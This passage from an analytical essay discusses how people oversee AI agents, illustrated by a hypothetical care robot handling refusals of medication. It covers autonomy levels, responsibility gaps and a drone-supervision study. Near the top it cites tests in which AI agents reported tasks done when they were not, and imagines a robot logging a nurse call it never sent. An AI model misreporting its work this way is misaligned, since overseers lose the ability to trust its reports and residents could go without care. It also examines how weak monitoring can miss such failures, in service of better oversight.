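- In a translation failure, the system doesn't capture what they wrote. The agenda has a trigger for confusion, but the technician implements it as "cannot state his name", so the robot treats a man who knows his name but thinks it is 1970 as lucid.
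- In a compliance failure, the robot has the right instruction and doesn't follow it. Baum and colleagues cite tests in which AI agents reported that they had completed tasks when they hadn't. A care robot might similarly record that it had called the nurse without sending the message.
- In an inspection failure, nobody compares the robot's conduct with the agenda. The monthly report shows 18 refusals, and the manager files it unread.

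The distinctions help staff work out what to fix. If the robot didn't call anyone about a confused man, staff can first check whether the agenda required a call, then whether the installed version matched the agenda, and then whether the robot followed the installed version. If the same thing happened in earlier months, they should also ask why their reviews missed it.

### Earning more autonomy

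More than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including AI companies and government institutes, reached a similar view after a meeting in Singapore in May 2026. They accept that people can't approve every step of a long task, and ask for human decisions at defined points that depend on an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. They also want developers to relax approval requirements for agents with a record of reliability.

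The defined points resemble escalation triggers, but Baum and colleagues give no rule for widening an agent's autonomy. A revision can widen or narrow that autonomy, and may depend on what people learn about their own commitments. The professor restricted her secretary agent even though it had made no mistake under the agenda, so a record of its mistakes would not have given her a reason to restrict it.

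A robot's actions can also remain risky as it becomes more reliable. Greater reliability doesn't make a sedative easier to reverse, for example. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) distinguishes what an agent can do from what an organisation is willing to be accountable for. It sets out five levels of permission, from "hands on" to "mind off", and predicts that most real applications will stay within the first three. At the third level, every action must have a person's approval, be reversible or come with some way of limiting the damage.

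Programmers can base such permissions on tests:

- In an example from *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026), a team gives an agent more freedom over routine updates after a quarter without incident, but still requires approval of its plan for any change to the login system.
- *Soei* (2026) proposes that coding agents should need specified evidence for each level of autonomy and lose a level automatically if their results get worse, for instance after a model upgrade.
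- *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a system for scientific computing, still requires approval whenever an agent submits a workflow. Its developers would relax this only with evidence that the agent could do the work reliably without human correction.

These tests provide evidence that doesn't depend on a supervisor's opinion, but no similar test can show whether the robot was right to accept a refusal.

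Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, instead use the correction rate, which is the share of an agent's outputs that people corrected in each batch. The agent gains autonomy in a skill only if this rate is below a set limit and lower than it was three batches earlier. A person must also authorise the change, and if the organisation has a validated automatic measure of quality, the batch must pass that too. The agent loses autonomy automatically if the correction rate rises too far or its cases become too unfamiliar. Taken literally, the rule would never promote an agent that made no mistakes, because its rate couldn't fall.

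Suppose a nurse corrects eight of the robot's decisions in one batch of 100 and only two three batches later. The robot may have improved, or it may have made ten mistakes in both batches while she went from noticing 80 per cent of them to noticing 20 per cent. In the second case, her inattention would also keep the correction rate too low to trigger a demotion. Weber and Taneja recognise this danger and also recommend planted errors. Their pilot used 40 to 60 prompts per condition and an AI judge. It measured the quality of the outputs, not whether the promotion rule gave autonomy to the right agents.

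For moral decisions, a convincing record would have to compare the robot's decisions with those nurses recorded before seeing them. The robot should also record what it would have done each time it called a nurse, since otherwise its record would cover only the cases that were easy for it. If two nurses agree in 90 per cent of cases, nobody should expect the robot to agree with either much more often. The nurses may share a fault, such as pressing frightened residents, so the home should ask residents and outsiders to judge some of the cases. The home should then look for patterns across residents, because the secretary agent could have passed a test of each decision and still shut out the students.

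The record should be longer where mistakes are worse. The cost rule gives the reliability the robot needs. By the sampling calculation, if a mistake is N times as bad as a call, it takes roughly 3N consecutive right decisions to establish that reliability. That means 11 for vitamins, where N is 4, and 59 for heart tablets, where N is 20. One home would have 59 refusals of heart tablets in about seven weeks. If N were 1,000 for some other drug, the robot would need 2,995 right decisions, and if that drug accounted for one refusal in 100, a single home would need 68 years to collect them. Homes could pool their records, but someone would have to judge each case independently. The nurse will probably have to keep answering calls about rare and dangerous decisions.

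### Paperwork, time and the missing test

Baum and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme could give an illusion of control. A home could produce an agenda, a schedule of reviews and a file of revisions while the robot carried on as before. They call this "oversight theatre" and concede that the scheme does not prevent it, but reply that parts of the scheme make it easier to recognise. A genuine agenda contains reasons rather than a flat list written to satisfy an inspector, and a genuine review looks at patterns across many actions. The person in charge must also answer to those the agent harms, whether or not she completed the paperwork.

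The reply is weak, because a home can write down excellent reasons and then install a system that doesn't follow them. Their account of tracking, which they take from work on meaningful human control, suggests a better check. A system tracks a reason only if it would behave differently if the reason were different. In a simulation, staff could delete the trigger for a third refusal and see whether the calls stop. If the robot behaves the same without it, that part of the agenda isn't controlling the robot. The check can't establish whether anyone reads the log, so a home would still need to plant patterns in it to test its reviewers.

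Another objection is that the scheme overburdens the supervisor. At 30 items an hour, the secretary agent handles 1,200 in a 40-hour week, and spending ten seconds on each would take the professor three hours and 20 minutes. She also has to revise the agenda and keep it consistent. Baum and colleagues agree that a supervisor without support will fail even if the system is sound. They want better tools and want employers to treat time for supervision as essential. But they don't estimate how much time a supervisor needs or how many actions she can review before her attention fails. Without those figures, a manager can't tell whether the agent saves more work than its oversight creates.

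No one has shown that the scheme works. Baum and colleagues offer a philosophical account but no trial of it. Jahn and colleagues cite two small implementations of parts of their system, one of them Dargasz's bridge agent, but haven't evaluated the whole system or studied how well it takes advice from real supervisors. Baum and colleagues say they are describing what good oversight requires, whether or not current systems can provide it. They think the evidence suggests that today's systems don't meet their three demands. If effective oversight of high-risk systems requires meeting those demands, they would postpone using such systems until the systems can meet them.

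That position is consistent and suitably cautious, but it makes the scheme hard to refute, because supporters can blame any bad result on a system that didn't meet the demands. A fair test would compare the scheme with the alternatives. Researchers could simulate several months of medicine rounds, with patterns like the painkiller refusals hidden among ordinary decisions. One group of nurses would write an agenda and revise it each month, while another would approve every response to a refusal. The researchers would count the serious mistakes, the patterns each group found and the hours it spent. If the nurses who approved every response did better in the same number of hours, a home would have reason to prefer approvals even if its robot met all three demands.

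## Autonomy and responsibility under each arrangement

A home that chooses approvals over a written agenda also decides how much the robot may settle for itself and who must explain its conduct to a resident's family. "Autonomy" here covers several freedoms, and a machine can have one without the others. The robot has freedom over means if it may choose how to do its job, such as which room to visit next. It has freedom over moral conflicts if it may decide whether a resident's refusal of a dose outweighs the harm of missing it. It has freedom over its own standards if it may decide to give refusals less weight in future.

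| Arrangement | Means | Moral conflicts | Own standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff write a rule in advance | Free within the rule | Only where the wording needs interpretation | None |
| A program derives a principle from settled cases | Free within the principle | Extends the ethicists' answers to new cases | None until people enter more cases |
| A nurse approves each response | Proposes only | Proposes only | None |
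| The robot weighs while a nurse watches | Free | Free unless she steps in | None |
| Staff review the log | Free | Free until staff change the instructions | None |
| The robot adjusts its own weights | Free | Free | Some, by a measure of success that people chose |
| Staff combine instructions, calls and reviews | Free within the limits | Free in cases that don't trigger a call | None |

Letting a robot choose only how to do its task can still have moral consequences. If it plans its medication round to save battery, the man at the far end of the corridor may get his painkiller last every night.

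Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025), in *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, object mainly to letting AI set its own standards. They use a three-level scale from 1990. A system at the lowest level achieves objectives that people set, one at the middle level also adapts to changes around it, and one at the highest level develops its own objectives. They argue that no AI should reach the highest level without responsible human oversight, and they reject any time limit on this restriction.

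But the scale has no separate category for moral conflicts. A robot could stay at the middle level for years, with objectives set entirely by the home, and still decide twelve times a day how much a resident's refusal counts. Adewumi and colleagues accept a similar point about autonomous weapons, which they consider a threat to humanity even at the middle level if nobody oversees them responsibly.

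Adam Poulsen, a contributor to *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents*, proposes "limited moral freedom" for care robots. The robot may make moral decisions only in situations people have chosen beforehand. For example, it could adapt its visits to whether a resident wants company or privacy. Poulsen would give a surgical robot no such freedom, because interrupting an operation to act on a moral judgement could injure the patient.

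### Whether an unsupervised machine needs moral reasoning

Some philosophers would give machines no freedom over moral conflicts. *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (van Wynsberghe and Robbins, 2018) makes the best-known case against artificial moral agents. Machine ethicists often argue that robots will inevitably work where they could harm people, and will therefore need moral reasoning. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply that a toaster can also harm people, and that a lift door that might close on someone needs a sensor rather than a moral theory. If a machine is too complex to predict, they would restrict where it operates. Nobody can predict the next move of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, but this does no harm because it only plays Go.

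They also doubt that people know which uses of a machine are wrong. For example, a car that won't start when its driver has been drinking could stop a woman from escaping a violent partner, even though the feature seems like a good idea.

*Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* has eight contributors, who agree that research on such machines is worthwhile but agree on little else. Winfield treats the subject as a scientific question and is sceptical about using the machines in the real world. Poulsen thinks they will become necessary in healthcare because there are too few carers. The Andersons consider it an advantage that their machines can't be morally responsible, because they want the blame for a machine's unethical behaviour to fall on the people who designed and built it.

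Fabio Fossa, another contributor, argues that the need for moral machines depends on the task. If a person must exercise moral agency to do a job, automating the job gives the machine a moral role, whether or not anyone meant it to. This seems right about the medicine round, since a nurse who offers tablets must also respond when someone refuses. But the robot may not have to reason about morality, because people may have done the reasoning for it.

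Cave, Nyrup and colleagues (2018), in *Motivations and Risks of Machine Ethics*, distinguish ethical alignment, which means behaving acceptably, from the capacity for ethical reasoning, which means being able to solve ethical problems. A cash machine can be ethically aligned without being able to reason about ethics, and people who can reason about ethics often behave unacceptably. Cave and colleagues imagine an automated factory in which the only moral concern is that the machines stop when a person walks in. Running the factory may be extremely complicated, and detecting the person may be hard, but the moral rule is simple and the designers can write it down.

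They call this causal complexity and contrast it with moral complexity, where ethicists can't state a general principle that determines exactly what to do, and the situations differ morally in too many ways to list. The machine's ethical reasoning becomes important only when both conditions hold. They probably hold for a robot that offers every kind of drug to every kind of resident, but not for one that carries only vitamins, even if it works all night without a nurse. Working without supervision therefore doesn't by itself create a need for moral reasoning, but it leaves nobody to handle the cases the designers couldn't foresee.

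Formosa and Ryan reach a similar position by asking when safety is not enough. They think a machine may need moral reasoning when doing nothing would allow harm, when it must weigh one person's safety against another's, or when safety conflicts with another value, as when a patient refuses medicine. They add the condition that handing the judgement to a person must be impossible, too slow, too inefficient, or otherwise unnecessary or inappropriate.

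That condition makes the conclusion depend on staffing. When a resident refuses a heart tablet, a nurse who can reach the bedside in two minutes can decide what to do, so the robot needn't. The same refusal may justify a robot that weighs the options itself if the nurse is alone with sixty residents. A manager could create the need for an artificial moral agent by cutting the night shift, which is a reason to ask first whether the home should hire another nurse.

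Formosa and Ryan are more convincing about restricted environments. Robbins later proposed driving zones for automated cars, with special signs and no pedestrians, cyclists or human drivers. Formosa and Ryan reply that this would confine the cars to a few places and leave people with more dangerous human drivers everywhere else. Their answer about the woman escaping her partner is weaker. They suggest that a car able to judge her situation might do better than one that refuses to start. Such a car might do better, but any drunk driver could tell it the same story.

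A machine's ethical reasoning may also help people supervise it. Cave and colleagues compare a system that recommends patients for one cancer treatment with a system that allocates treatment across a whole hospital. People can judge the first by counting deaths and unnecessary treatments, but they disagree about which patients the second should put first, so they need to know its reasons as well as its outcomes. The care robot is like the second system, because a month without medical harm doesn't show that it treated the residents with respect.

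The risks are serious too. If some moral conflicts have no single right answer, a machine will need some way to choose, and a large manufacturer would spread its own method to thousands of homes. Staff could also lose their moral skills or never acquire them. Cave and colleagues describe healthcare workers who rely on a robot and don't learn when to insist that a patient take his medicine. Formosa and Ryan think this calls for caution in care work but not a ban, and that it would be perverse to reject better moral decisions just to keep people in practice. Cave and colleagues are more cautious. They see good initial reasons to build such machines, but only if people can manage the risks, perhaps by confining the machines to low-risk settings. A home could follow that advice by letting the robot weigh refusals of vitamins and leaving refusals of heart tablets to nurses.

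### Whose reasons the machine follows

People in a home may give its robot some freedom over moral conflicts and still want its behaviour to depend on human reasons. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven call this meaningful human control, and Baum and colleagues build on their account. It requires both tracking and tracing. Tracking means that the system's behaviour changes when the relevant people's reasons do. Tracing means that at least one person who designs or operates the system understands what it can do and is in a position to take moral responsibility for it.

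Later work calls a reason near if it bears on a single action, like the professor's full diary, and distant if it is a commitment that should guide many actions, like her duty to her students. When the care robot accepted one woman's refusal of a painkiller 18 times, it responded well to every near reason but neglected a distant one, the home's commitment to her health.

The philosopher Herman Veluwenkamp adds that the system should track reasons that count in favour of an act, not whatever happens to motivate people. If a robot accepted more refusals because the nurses had complained about calls, it would be tracking their irritation, which doesn't justify leaving a resident without his tablet. Veluwenkamp also acknowledges that a resident's health may give everyone a reason to act, so tracking that reason doesn't identify who is responsible. Baum and colleagues answer that many reasons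 belong to a role, as when a nurse has a particular duty to this man because she is his nurse. Their answer works only where someone clearly has such a role, and they restrict their account to those cases.

The two conditions give different results at the three times of weighing.

Weighing in advance suits distant reasons, because staff have time to work out their commitments. It handles near reasons less well, since the robot responds only to those that somebody listed. Tracking also fails when people change their minds and nobody updates the instructions. Tracing can be difficult because many people contribute. The ethicists who settled the cases may never have seen the home, and the technician who installed the principle may have left. The home needs someone on staff who understands the current instructions and accepts responsibility for using them.

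At run time, a nurse at the bedside can respond to near reasons that nobody listed, such as the resident's fear of one of her colleagues. She is less likely to notice a distant reason that shows up only over a month of decisions. To meet the tracing condition, she must understand the system as well as have her name on the approval. If the robot does the weighing, its decisions trace back to the people who deployed it, and they can check tracking by changing one fact and seeing whether the robot's decision changes.

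Review can't make a past decision responsive to reasons. It can reveal distant reasons that the staff overlooked, and if they revise the instructions, the next decisions will be responsive to those reasons. A reviewer is easy to identify, but she is responsible for what she does with the log, not for a decision that someone else's rule produced before she read it.

### Answering for harm without fault

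Philosophers usually hold people responsible for a harm only if they had some control over what happened and could have known about it. Suppose the robot accepts a lucid man's refusal of a tablet on the doctor's low-risk list. Stopping the tablet makes another of his medicines dangerously strong, an effect that no doctor had recorded, and he dies. The nurse received no call, and the robot followed the manager's careful instructions. Nobody seems to meet the usual conditions for responsibility, and philosophers call this a responsibility gap.

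Formosa and Ryan regard such gaps as a practical problem that law or convention can solve. One proposal they cite would make every user of a driverless car pay a tax or insurance premium to cover the risks to others. They compare a robot owner's responsibility to that of a dog owner who can't fully control his dog. Insurance would compensate the dead man's family, but some people would still want to see a particular person punished. The philosopher John Danaher calls this a retribution gap. The family may also want an explanation, which an insurer can't give.

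Baum and colleagues focus on the explanation. They adopt an idea from their co-author Maximilian Kiener, which they call strict moral answerability. A person is answerable for a harm if those affected may demand her reasons. Whether she is also to blame depends on how good her answer is. The manager might justify the instructions by showing that they were right, or excuse herself by conceding that they were inadequate but showing that she couldn't reasonably have known. She might also show that the robot didn't cause the death or that this kind of harm lay outside her role. If none of these replies is available, she can acknowledge the harm and apologise. The family keeps its right to an answer even if nobody can reconstruct how the robot reached its decision.

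The manager is strictly answerable, meaning she must answer even if she did everything her role required. Lawyers use "strict" in this sense for some offences, for which a person can be liable without intention, recklessness or negligence.

David Shoemaker's account of responsibility conflicts with this. He holds that a person is answerable for a harm only if it reflects her judgement, so that she could fittingly look back and revise how she decides. If the manager's instructions were faultless, she has nothing to revise. He also argues that people can answer only for what they had an opportunity to respond to in the situation, and nobody can respond to a danger that nobody could foresee.

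Kiener accepts that answerability requires an opportunity but distinguishes two kinds. The manager had no opportunity to respond to this danger on the night the man refused his tablet. She did have an earlier opportunity to take precautions against harm from missed medicine, for example by having a pharmacist check the low-risk list every month. Taking such precautions is already a response to the reasons against the harm. Kiener concludes that the earlier opportunity is enough to make the manager answerable, even if this particular death was unforeseeable.

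The reply depends on how the kind of harm is described. The manager had plenty of time to guard against harm from missed doses in general, but none to guard against an interaction that no one had recorded. Baum and colleagues use her role to choose the description, just as a driver's role requires guarding against collisions and a surgeon's role requires guarding against injuries during the operation. This works for established professions but is less clear for the supervisor of a care robot, because nobody has yet worked out what that job includes.

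Shoemaker could also object that she is then answering for her precautions, not for the death. That may be more accurate. But the family would hear the same account either way, and Kiener's view has the practical advantage that they wouldn't have to prove fault before anyone had to speak to them.

Baum and colleagues use the four failures of oversight to decide who else must answer. If the manager wrote careless instructions or never read the log, she is at fault in the ordinary way and may deserve blame. If the system failed to represent good instructions or didn't follow them, the provider must answer. Both may have to answer for the same death, and Baum and colleagues deny that one party's responsibility reduces the other's. They therefore expect that there will more often be too many answerable people than too few, and think that institutions can decide whom a family should approach first.

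They leave open who must pay compensation, and they set aside cases in which several people share oversight. The second omission is considerable for a care home, where a doctor compiles the list, a manager approves the instructions and four nurses take turns with the screen. Even if all of them are fully answerable, the family could go from one to the next and hear from each that somebody else knew the details.

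### Luck

Under strict answerability, who has to answer for harm still depends partly on luck. Suppose 1,000 homes use the same careful instructions with the same innocent omission, and each home has a one in 500 chance in a year that the omission harms someone. About two managers a year will have to explain the harm to a family, though they were no less careful than the other 998.

Philosophers call this moral luck, which arises when people's moral standing seems to depend on things they didn't control. Baum and colleagues argue that under their scheme, a supervisor depends on her written instructions happening to cover the cases that arise, and no longer on the robot happening to act well in one case. They hold that she is answerable for what the robot does within her role whether or not things go well, and that distinguishing between a justification, an excuse and a fault should keep her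 from being blamed for bad luck.

In principle, the distinction protects the two unlucky managers, because their omission was no worse than anyone else's. In practice, people tend to rate a decision lower after a bad outcome, as Aiyer and colleagues found with the heart operation, so a panel that knows about the death may decide the manager should have foreseen it. The panel could reduce this risk by also reading the instructions from several homes where nobody died, without knowing which home was which. If it can't tell the unlucky manager's instructions from the others, it has no grounds to blame her for them.

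### Supervisors with six choices or one

An employer can also weaken a supervisor's responsibility through the design of her screen. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested how people's sense of responsibility changes as an AI system narrows their choices. They recruited 280 people online and kept the data from 274. Each participant supervised a delivery drone through ten 40-second videos. In each, the drone ran into trouble, such as bad weather, and the participant had up to seven seconds to choose from six actions or reject them all.

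A simulated AI system greyed out actions as unsafe, leaving participants six, four, two or one to choose from, depending on their group. In the first nine videos, a correct action always remained. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, so that everyone experienced a failure. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they agreed with several statements, including "I was responsible for the crash of the drone."

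Participants with one action felt less responsible than those with two, four or six, and the other three groups didn't differ significantly from one another. A standard conversion of the test statistic suggests that the number of actions accounts for about 36 per cent of the variation in the ranked answers, a large effect. Participants with one action also felt they had less causal influence on the crash and knew less about it. Ratings of the developer's responsibility didn't change significantly. Faas and colleagues' abstract reports no change in the AI system's responsibility, but their results show a small difference between one action and six.

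Participants with one action also made the most accurate decisions in the first nine videos, as expected, since the only action available was correct. Reducing the choice from six actions to four or two did not significantly improve accuracy. The safety benefit therefore appeared only in the group whose only choice was whether to reject the action. That group rejected it in only about 3 per cent of decisions, and the other groups rejected all the actions offered in fewer than 2 per cent, perhaps because doing nothing couldn't help the drone.

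Faas and colleagues conclude that designers can remove ineffective options without reducing people's sense of responsibility, as long as a meaningful choice remains. This is plausible, but the result from the last video is a reason for caution. Nobody could have prevented that crash, yet participants who could choose among six actions felt more responsible than participants who had only one, presumably because they thought another action would have worked.

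A manufacturer could exploit this. If a nurse's screen offered "accept the refusal" beside an absurd alternative, such as calling an ambulance about a vitamin, she might feel that she had made the decision even though the robot had made it. Faas and colleagues warn against such pseudo-choices and argue that these shouldn't satisfy legal requirements for human oversight. They also acknowledge that their participants weren't trained supervisors and that no real drone crashed. The task also had correct answers, so it can't show how people feel after settling a moral conflict.

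The experiment also can't establish who is responsible, because people can feel responsible for things they couldn't affect or innocent of things they caused. Kiener's two kinds of opportunity provide a better test. Suppose a nurse can only press "approve", on a screen she didn't choose and under instructions she didn't write. She has no meaningful choice when the refusal occurs and had no earlier chance to take precautions. If the home names her as the supervisor, she is responsible in name only. The manager who bought the screen and the manufacturer did have an earlier chance, so the family should direct their questions to those two.

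The home could make the nurse's responsibility real by adding a second button that sends a colleague to the bedside, if one is free. It could also give her a say when the staff revise the instructions. She would then be responsible for more than she is now, and would need enough time on her shift to do the job properly.
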